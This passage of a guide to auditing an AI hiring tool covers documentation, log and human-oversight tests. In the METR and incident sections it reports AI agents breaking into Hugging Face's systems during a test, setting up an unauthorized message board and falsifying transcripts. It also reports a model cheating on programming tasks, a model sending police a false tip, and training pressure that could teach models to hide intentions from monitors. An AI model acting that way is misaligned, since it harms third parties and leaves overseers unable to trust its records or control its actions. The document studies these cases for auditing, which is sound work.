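Targeted selection is useful when the auditor already has a suspicion. Suppose the auditor reads the 40 reasons that reviewers wrote fastest and finds ten bad ones. This does not mean that 25% of all reasons are bad, and the PCAOB standard on evidence does not allow auditors to project such results to the whole population. But ten confirmed faults are a good reason to investigate further, and they could be material if they all harmed the same group. The auditor should keep these 40 items separate from the random sample, because adding them would distort the estimated rate of bad reasons.

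Unannounced visits help when the auditor needs to watch people work, since people may behave differently if they know about a visit in advance. The agency could agree to visits on five days in the quarter without knowing which days the auditor will choose. If reviewers rush their work on 10 of the quarter's 64 working days, five randomly chosen days have a 59% chance of including at least one of them. Ten visits would raise this to 84%. Reviewers may still slow down once they see the auditor arrive, so the auditor should compare the time reviewers spend on each case during visits with the logged times for other days.

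## Judging whether documentation is good enough

Once the sampling plan is ready, the auditor can start on the first of the hiring agency's three duties, the technical documentation. The agreed criterion allows at most 5% of the file's factual claims to be wrong and no undocumented material changes. A file could meet both conditions and still be too confusing to use, or gradually become outdated as the tool changes. The auditor therefore runs four tests, and the first two determine whether the agency meets the criterion. The parties set no pass mark for the other two, so the auditor only reports their results.

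| Test | Starting point | Comparison | Fault it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A claim in the file | The system and its raw records | False statements |
| Completeness | The system's change history and incidents | The file | Omissions |
| Usefulness | A task that the file should support | What a competent outsider can do with the file | Vague, buried or missing information |
| Currency | Dates and version numbers in the file | Dates of changes to the system | Statements that used to be true |

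### Accuracy

The auditor first lists the claims, because one sentence may contain several. For example, "In November we tested the tool on 2,000 applications for five kinds of job" contains a date, a number of applications and a number of job types, any of which could be wrong. The auditor then picks claims at random and checks each against what it describes. If the agency wrote that the tool ignores age, the auditor inspects the tool's inputs and runs it on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. To check a test result, the auditor recalculates it from the raw scores.

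In a random sample, a claim about the screen layout counts as much as a claim about a bias test. The auditor therefore also checks every claim that would change the agency's case for the tool if it were false.

### Completeness

To check that the file is complete, the auditor works in the opposite direction, starting from records the agency keeps for its own purposes, such as a history of software changes, a list of incidents and a folder of complaints. The auditor picks out everything material in these records and looks for it in the file.

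The two directions catch different faults. An auditor who starts from the file can check every claim in it and will still miss what it omits, as with interventions missing from the logs. An auditor who starts from the change history would not discover that a bias test described in the file was invented, because a test that never happened leaves no entry.

The completeness test can miss anything left out of the records the auditor starts from. An engineer might change a setting without using the normal release process, so the auditor should also compare copies of the tool's settings from the start and end of the quarter. A list of all the ways people can reach the system is useful too, since a safeguard that works on the main website may be missing elsewhere.

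### Usefulness

In AIReg-Bench, legal experts scored excerpts of documentation, which shows what they thought of the text. An auditor can learn more by watching someone use it. The auditor of the hiring tool gives the file to three people who understand recruitment software but have never worked with this tool, and asks them to:

- state when an employer must not use the tool;
- name the groups of applicants for whom it is least accurate;
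- explain how to stop it and what happens to applications in the queue.

The auditor determines the correct answers beforehand from test records and interviews with the engineers, because if they came from the file, any mistake in it would count as correct. The outsiders may not contact the agency. They must also cite the passage behind each answer, so that they cannot rely on general knowledge. This matters even more if the outsider is a language model, which may fill a gap with a plausible guess.

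A confident wrong answer is the worst result, because a real user would act on it. Answering that the information is not in the file is less harmful, but if it is on page 61, the agency needs to reorganise the file. Three people are too few to estimate how often readers in general would fail, but if all three fail on the same question, the fault is probably in the file.

### Currency

Anyone can put a new date on a cover page without updating the text, so the auditor compares the date of each section's last real edit with the dates of the changes that affect it. If the agency retrained the tool on Monday and rewrote the section on training data on Friday, that section was out of date for four days.

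The AI Act doesn't define how quickly providers must update the documentation after a change. In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report on its Claude models every three to six months. Each report must describe the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication, so shortly before the next report, a reader could be relying on facts that are seven months old. The policy also requires separate updates for much more capable models, which reduces the problem.

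A list of corrections helps readers who have already relied on an earlier version. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. The report's dated changelog lets readers of the first version see that the testing was narrower than they might have thought.

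### Studies of published documentation

Researchers know more about what developers publish than about whether it is true. The largest early study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024), examined model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Model cards are short documents that developers publish alongside a model to describe its training, performance and limits. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, although someone deciding whether a model is safe to use would need the last two most.

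The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives large developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, such as disclosing the wages they pay for data labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten developers averaged 37 points in the first edition, in October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power.

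Part of the fall may come from changes in the scoring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that 2025 was the first year the researchers changed the indicators, and they also added new companies. The new companies cannot explain the drop in Meta's own score from 60 to 31, but the new indicators may explain part of it. Differences within a single year are easier to interpret. On Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses average about five times as many points as the other nine on indicators about the resources used to build a model.

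The index measures disclosure, so it covers only a small part of what an auditor needs to know. A company could earn a point with a figure that its own records contradict. Another could keep an excellent technical file for regulators and score badly because the file is private. An outsider needs access to a company's internal information to judge whether its documentation is accurate or complete.

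### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had some of that access. It has reviewed three documents in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. METR had to judge a developer's description of its own system, as a reviewer of technical files under the AI Act would, although these documents are not such files.

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted text, a draft of its own internal review and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions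 its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or explain each one.

In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before responding. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, discovered that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

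METR agreed that the risk was low and that the redactions were reasonable. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised the report. However, METR had to take Anthropic's word for much of the private evidence. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into the newer model. It had also planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

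METR was more critical of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. METR had also seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment did not catch. On one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs.

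METR asked more than two dozen questions this time. From one reply, it learned that an experiment testing how well the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in other experiments. An auditor should react the same way to an error that makes a company look worse than it is.

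### The survey of 16 employees

In the same review, METR questioned a small staff survey that was Anthropic's main evidence about the model's ability to automate research. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR pointed out that three participants had first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. In March 2026, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

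That was not quite right either. Anthropic repeated the result in its February 2026 Risk Report, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the section containing it. This time METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. The first outside review had missed the mistake, and even in the second METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. An auditor checking a claim like this should ask for the original answers and messages.

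The survey would have been weak evidence even with 16 clear answers, because the lowest option was "<50%". A participant who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

METR agreed with the section's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. In effect, the report failed a usefulness test, because expert readers could not reach its conclusion from its evidence. An auditor who finds such a gap should report it separately from any view on whether the system is safe.

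The report was also becoming outdated by the time METR published its review in May. According to a system card quoted in *joanv's shortform*, an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview entered internal use on 24 February, which joanv believes was the day the Risk Report came out. METR noted that neither the report nor its review applied to that model.

### A gap that nobody had described

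The most serious known fault in the February report is that it didn't mention that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and that Anthropic disclosed it in August. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often poorly.

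In February Anthropic listed the people who could use its models without these filters. The list included up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, users of a product for people with US security clearances, and a few hundred others. Some passages were redacted, so outsiders could not tell whether the public list was complete. In August Anthropic revealed that it was not, writing that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. A check of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

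An accuracy test could easily have missed this gap. If an auditor had compared the few hundred exemptions with a register of approved exemptions, the numbers might well have matched. A list of every route to the models would have been a better starting point. METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so the episode does not show that it overlooked the gap.

The terms of a review can also steer an auditor away from omissions. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether a report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks". Reviewers can raise other concerns, but they could answer that question fully without looking for risks the company had missed.

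For the August report, Anthropic tried something closer to a completeness test by giving a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and called the section it reviewed largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. The model had an obvious conflict of interest, which it acknowledged, so a finding of no problems would have been hard to trust. Its criticisms are still useful because people can check them against the records.

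### Common failures

Some documentation is boilerplate that would fit almost any product. "The tool may be less accurate for some groups" is true of nearly every hiring tool, so an employer learns nothing about this one from it. The auditor can test for this by putting a competitor's name into a sentence and checking whether it would still be true. A short entry can still be useful, such as "Not tested on applications written in languages other than English."

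Other documents exist mainly for the audit. If the version history shows that staff wrote most of the file in the week before the auditor arrived, they were probably not using it to run the tool. Their account may still be accurate, but the auditor should look for records made when the work was done, such as dated test results. Evidence gathered for a formal decision can have a similar weakness. Anthropic's survey named the risk threshold under consideration in its title, and its most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged answers that understated the model's abilities.

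Claims can also be too vague to disprove. In its 2025 review, METR criticised Anthropic's claim that a model could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and suggested that Anthropic state how long such a task would take. In its first 2026 review, METR also objected that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count against its conclusion.

The hiring agency's file includes the sentence "The tool is regularly monitored for fairness." The auditor asks what would make this untrue. If the agency says a month without a check would make it untrue, it can change "regularly" to "monthly", and the auditor can look for the monthly results. If nobody can answer, the auditor counts the sentence as uncheckable. Ignoring such sentences would let a company raise its measured accuracy by making its claims vaguer.

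### The hiring agency's file

The auditor finds 640 factual claims in the agency's file and 90 statements that are too vague to check. The auditor samples 59 of the 640 claims, and all are true. A sample of that size with no errors satisfies the 5% limit, so the file passes on accuracy.

The auditor then turns to the change history, which has 46 entries for the quarter. Because the criterion allows no undocumented material change, the auditor examines all of them. Two assessors, working separately, judge five to be material. Three of these are in the file, but the other two are not:

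- In the sixth week, the agency retrained the tool on more recent applications.
- In the tenth week, an engineer raised the score an applicant needs to go forward from 60 to 65.

The accuracy test could not detect either change. The file describes how version 1.0 was trained, and that description remained accurate after version 1.1 replaced version 1.0. The required score does not appear in the file, so there was no claim to check. When the auditor asks the three outsiders what score an applicant needs, all three reply that the score is not in the file.

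To find out how much the second change mattered, the auditor applies the old cut-off to the roughly 2,300 recommendations made after the change. Under the old cut-off, the tool would have recommended another 140 applicants. Some of them might have been unsuitable, but a client would want to know that the standard had changed.

The agency offers to add both changes to the file immediately. That would help future readers, and the auditor can mention the correction in the report, but the agency still fails the documentation criterion. The criterion covers the quarter, and at the end of the quarter the file still described a tool that the agency had stopped using seven weeks earlier. The auditor reports accuracy and completeness separately, because clients who read only that the documentation failed might assume it was full of false statements.

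## Judging whether logs are adequate

The hiring agency's second duty is to keep adequate event logs. Under the agreed criterion, an outsider must be able to reconstruct every human intervention from them, including who acted, when, what that person saw and what they decided. The auditor checks three properties separately:

- **Retention:** the agency has kept the logs for the required period.
- **Integrity:** nobody has altered them.
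- **Answerability:** they contain enough information to answer the questions people are likely to ask.

Software can check well whether the agency has kept a log and whether anyone has altered it. But a log that passes both checks can still be useless if it never included the relevant facts.

### Retention and integrity

The script that checks the dates on the stored files should also look for missing days and open some of the oldest files to confirm that they are still readable.

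Many systems protect integrity with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from some data, and changing a single character of the data produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the previous one:

new hash = H(new entry + previous hash)

The function H calculates each entry's hash. If someone changes entry 500, its stored hash no longer matches, and a program can detect this by recalculating the chain. A company that controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash as well. But if it sent the latest hash to an outside party every day, the change would be detectable because the new chain would not match the outside party's copies.

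A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades records by the strongest kind of tampering they can withstand. Outside copies of the hashes protect a record from later changes. To prevent someone from inventing an entry before it enters the chain, a company needs stronger measures, such as hardware that can prove which program produced the entry.

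They also warn that a record can be unaltered but incomplete. In their example, a company recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses with a program that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses, the program returned exactly that many bytes, so it had probably cut the page off. The hash of a cut-off page is valid, but it verifies only the part that was recorded. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excludes and why. The auditor can ask the hiring agency for the same three facts about every log file.

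### When a log can answer a question

Suppose another employer's tool rejects an applicant at 14:30, and the system emails her automatically at 14:32. She asks whether anyone could have stepped in. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for whether a log can settle yes-or-no questions like this about specific events. The log needs two features:

- **Typing:** it shows which legal category each event belongs to, such as a transfer of protected data.
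- **Relation:** it records the connection on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at that moment or where a piece of information came from.

If two histories would leave identical logs, but the answer to a question is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, nobody can work out the answer from the log.

Janssen applies this to four questions, including "Was a human able to intervene?" In one history, a recruiter had permission to cancel a rejection and saw it two minutes before the email went out. In another, her permission had expired the day before. A basic log, which records only what happened, when, and whether the system allowed it, would be the same in both cases. The log would also have to show who had the authority to intervene and how much time they had, and a person would still have to judge whether two minutes was enough.

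Another of the four questions is whether an information barrier held. Janssen describes a company with two AI agents, one that can read confidential documents about a deal and one that can send messages to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted, so a basic log shows nothing wrong. The barrier failed only if information from the documents reached the message. To check this, an investigator needs a record of where the message's contents came from, and labels showing which source was confidential and which recipient should not have had the information. The hiring agency would face a similar question if it promised to keep medical details from disability requests out of its rankings.

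The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a log could have both features and still be incomplete or false. A log also cannot capture information that travels outside the recorded channels, such as when a person reads something on one screen and types it into another. The criterion does not cover questions about general patterns, such as whether a tool is fair.

A sceptic could call the criterion trivial, because nobody can answer a question from a record that lacks the necessary information. Janssen acknowledges this possibility and has designed an experiment to test it. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a basic log, one using a log with relations, and one using a log with relations and legal types. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. The July 2026 report contains no results because Janssen had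 not yet recruited the panels.

Even without results, the criterion is useful as a checklist. Janssen accepts any "functionally equivalent" form, so an auditor should not fail a log for lacking formal labels if an outsider can get the same information by matching the log with the staff rota. He also points out that the AI Act's article on logging does not explicitly require either feature, so a company could meet its logging duty and still be unable to show that anyone could have intervened.

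The problem is harder when AI agents pass tasks to one another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call for records that show whose authority an agent used, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, they reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, limit it to what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

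### Records from two incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a team of three spent six days at OpenAI examining records. The team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

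These records were good enough for METR to work out how the agents had organised the attack and why they joined it. But the transcripts did not give a time for each action, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some activity was also missing, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset.

METR estimates that agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would not have exposed this, because the output was already false when it reached the transcript. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

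METR checked for missing transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR substantially revised its report after receiving the rest.

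OpenAI had many of these records before it knew that its agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July.

A much smaller incident took longer to discover. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. They then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*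 that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover it.

The police had a record of the tip, but nothing in their account suggests that they knew an AI model had sent it. Anthropic could later identify the model and its task, so it evidently had some record too, but nobody seems to have searched it in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category for submitting a sensitive form on a real website. If a company labels such events when they happen, a program can alert someone the same day.

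Searches can also miss whole groups of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while collecting records for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If it had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have lost the evidence of the January incident by August.

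### The reconstruction test

Reading a description of the log would not show the auditor whether it works in practice. A better test is to make known events happen and see whether someone can reconstruct them:

1. **List the questions.** The auditor asks what a regulator, a client or an injured person would want to know after something went wrong.
2. **Stage events.** People carry out a set of interventions on the system while the auditor keeps a private record of each one.
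3. **Reconstruct them.** Someone who was not present tries to establish what happened, using only the company's records.
4. **Search in the other direction.** The auditor finds real events in other sources, such as emails and complaints, and looks for them in the log.

For the hiring tool, the questions might include these:

| Who asks | Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected applicant | Who confirmed my rejection, and what did they see? | The reviewer's identity, the time, and a copy of the screen or enough data to recreate it |
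| A rejected applicant | Which version of the tool assessed me? | The version number and the cut-off score on that day |
| A regulator | Could someone have stopped the tool when it went wrong? | Who was on duty with authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| A client | Which applicants did the fault affect? | A link between the stop and the applications waiting at the time |

The second question matters because the agency raised its cut-off from 60 to 65 in the tenth week. An applicant who scored 62 would have gone forward in week nine but not in week eleven. A reviewer could not see this from the logs unless they included the cut-off. Driouich and colleagues treat a missing link between a log and the system's version as a separate type of compliance gap, alongside missing events, missing fields, short retention, and manual or sampled logging.

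The staged events should cover every kind of intervention, including rare ones, and some should happen under awkward conditions, such as two reviewers opening the same application at once or someone overturning a recommendation just before midnight. The people who maintain the logs should not know which events are staged, in case they take extra care with them. The auditor uses invented applications so that the test does not affect real applicants, and excludes the invented applications from the quarter's figures.

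The auditor runs most of the test on the live system because a copy, though safer to use, might have different logging settings. The auditor schedules any use of the stop control for a quiet hour, with a manager's approval.

The person reconstructing the events gets the logs and a guide to their fields, but cannot ask the agency's engineers for help. They can answer "cannot tell", as the experts in Janssen's planned experiment could. The auditor also asks about a few events that never happened, to catch guesses. The auditor records how long each answer takes, because an applicant may have only a short time to appeal.

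Successful reconstructions do not prove that every real event is in the log. If an outsider reconstructed all of 20 randomly selected interventions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Staged events are not a random sample, so that limit does not strictly apply to them. However, logging faults often affect every event of the same kind, so a few staged events of each kind can reveal such faults quickly. Searching other sources helps find faults that occur irregularly.

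### Standards for logging

Two standards under development should eventually help auditors decide what a log ought to contain. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft defines common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logs, and companies should use it with a risk management system.

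The other is European and deals more directly with the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft that the European standards bodies circulated for comment in May, covers how to choose which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and when to reconsider that choice of events. It groups events by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, detecting substantial modifications and helping deployers monitor a system. This could help a provider decide what level of traceability is "appropriate", which the Act leaves open.

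*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither standard was final in June 2026, though the international one had reached its final draft. DIN, the German standards body, now gives the international standard a 2026 date on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards gives June 2027 as the European version's publication date. If that date holds, the European version will be available before the hiring tool goes into service in January 2028.

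An auditor could use either standard to find missing kinds of events, but would still need the reconstruction test, because a company can log every kind of event on a list without recording how the events are connected.

### Privacy and cost

The simplest way to make a log more complete is to record everything. The agency could film its reviewers' screens, for instance. With twelve reviewers working seven hours a day for 64 days, this would produce 5,376 hours of video a quarter. An investigator could see exactly what a reviewer saw, but the agency would be watching its staff all day. It would also be storing another copy of thousands of applicants' personal details, and anyone who broke into the archive would get them all.

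Reading logs often costs more than storing them. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI for its models. Most transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, and the agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. Janssen predicts diminishing benefits from adding entries without types or relations.

The agency can usually get most of the benefit of filming reviewers' screens by logging a few well-chosen fields. It can log the version of the application and the screen layout that each reviewer opened, so that an investigator can recreate the page. This takes little space and does not record what else the reviewer did that day. It works only if the agency also keeps the old layouts and applications, and the log does not show whether the reviewer scrolled down.

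Hash chains can conflict with privacy too, because deleting an applicant's details from an entry breaks the chain. The agency can avoid this by storing personal details separately and putting only their hash in the chain. It should add a random number to the details before calculating the hash, and delete that number when it deletes the details. Otherwise, someone could hash a list of likely names and look for a match.

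Fuller logging is easiest to justify for rare events with serious consequences. An ordinary acceptance might need only a few fields, while a use of the stop control should have a detailed record. Because these events are rare, the extra detail adds little overhead.

### The hiring agency's logs

The agency's logs pass the automated checks. The files cover every day of the quarter, the hash chain is intact, and its daily hashes match the copies held by an outside company. The auditor then stages 40 interventions and gives the logs to someone who was not present.

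| Staged event | Number | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overturns a recommendation | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer refers a case to a team leader | 9 | 9 |
| Reviewer corrects an applicant's details | 8 | 8 |
| Reviewer uses the stop control | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 37 |

The pattern of failures is much more informative than the overall rate of 92.5%. If three failures fell at random among the 40 events, the chance that they would be exactly the three uses of the stop control is 1 in 9,880, so the auditor looks for a common cause.

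Each time, the log contains the entry "service stopped" and the correct time. A script that checked whether every use of the stop control left an entry would have passed all three. But the same entry appears whenever engineers restart the tool for maintenance. The log does not record who stopped the tool, what was on their screen or which applications were waiting. In Janssen's terms, the log lacks the type of event and the relations that an investigator needs.

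The auditor next checks whether this affected any real interventions. Apart from the staged events, the quarter's log contains nine "service stopped" entries. Seven match entries in the maintenance calendar. The eighth matches an email in which a reviewer told her team leader she had stopped the tool because it was ranking people for the wrong vacancy, but nobody can explain the ninth.

Stops need a proper record even if, as the agency argues, reviewers hardly ever stop the tool but overturn recommendations every day. That difference in frequency would matter if the auditor were estimating what share of all interventions goes unrecorded. But people use the stop control when the tool may be going wrong for many applicants at once. The tool makes about 156 recommendations a working day, so a one-day fault could affect that many people, and without a proper record of the stop, the agency might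 not be able to identify them all.

The agency fails because the criterion allows no confirmed gaps. The auditor reports the result for each kind of event, so clients can see that the records of overturned recommendations did well in the test.

The agency can easily repair the fault by making the stop control automatically record the user's account, the screen they had open and the list of waiting applications. The control should ask for the user's reason afterwards, because asking first would delay the stop.

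## Testing whether human oversight works

The hiring agency's third duty is human oversight. Its logs record who accepted or overturned each recommendation, but not how carefully they reviewed it. The agreed criterion is that reviewers must detect at least 60% of the tool's wrong recommendations, measured at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. To test this, the auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong, and the most reliable way is to plant wrong ones.

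### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test oversight. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that reviewers have had training. The assessor can also run an experiment in which reviewers oversee the system for a set time, and measure how often they notice and correct bad outputs.

A checklist is cheap and easy to repeat. However, no checklist is complete, because it could always go into more detail about reviewers' skills or the length of their shifts. A company could also tick every box while its reviewers caught nothing. An experiment measures whether oversight achieves its purpose, but it requires expertise in studying people, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the experiment, for instance whether to do so after each software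 update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. This saves money, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. Walter (2023) is stricter, arguing in a policy brief that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Recent definitions of effective oversight also focus on results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) expects it to have a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

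The auditor of the hiring tool therefore works in three stages:

1. **Design review:** check whether reviewers have the time, information and authority to correct the tool, and whether anything discourages them from doing so.
2. **Observation:** watch reviewers at work and compare what they do with the logs.
3. **Seeded errors:** mix known mistakes into their ordinary work and count how many they correct.

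The two less demanding stages come first because they may make the third unnecessary. If managers reversed every override, there would be little point in measuring how many errors reviewers noticed. But good results in the first two stages cannot replace the third, because neither measures how many errors reviewers catch.

### Do people catch AI mistakes?

The best-known critique of oversight rules is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 policy documents that restrict fully automated decisions, stress human discretion or require "meaningful" human input. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot provide the protection these policies rely on.

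Some of the failures Green describes are cases of automation bias. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In other cases, people intervened and made things worse. US judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green argues that oversight policies create a false sense of security and help vendors and governments avoid responsibility.

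Some of the evidence is positive. Green himself mentions that staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes the research as mixed, and notes that on certain tasks people and systems decide more accurately together when the person must choose from options the system proposes. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a particular company's reviewers will fail or that they will succeed.

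*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, such as adding up numbers against the clock, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

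The professionals were in three groups. One had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed both kinds equally. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, but with the generic AI they favoured men.

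The professionals often overrode the AI, but this did not remove its bias. When the AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override it.

People followed AI much more closely in an American experiment described in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). In 1,526 hiring scenarios, 528 people had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two white candidates and two from another racial group had similar qualifications. The researchers added an unqualified fifth candidate to hide the purpose of the study, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose both groups equally. When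 the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90% of the time.

The difference may be because the American candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. This also makes the bias hard for a reviewer to notice, because no single recommendation is clearly wrong and the pattern appears only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone looks for such patterns in the combined results. Planting individual errors tests only the first kind. To test the second, the auditor could plant a batch of recommendations that favours one group and see whether the person who monitors the agency's statistics notices.

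### Silent and visible defects

The experiment closest to what the auditor needs is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 programmers each worked on six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and on the remaining two it contained an error that the check missed. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

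Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a further reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check.

Several other results affect how to design a test:

- **The choice of error matters.** Participants fixed 8% of the silent errors in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.
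- **Feedback changes behaviour.** The success rate was 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results.
- **Alertness may fade quickly.** Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.
- **Time is a useful clue.** Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

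The third result comes from very few people, and these findings may not apply to recruiters. They are still good reasons to use several kinds of error, spread the errors over the whole quarter and withhold the results until the end.

### Planted cases in other fields

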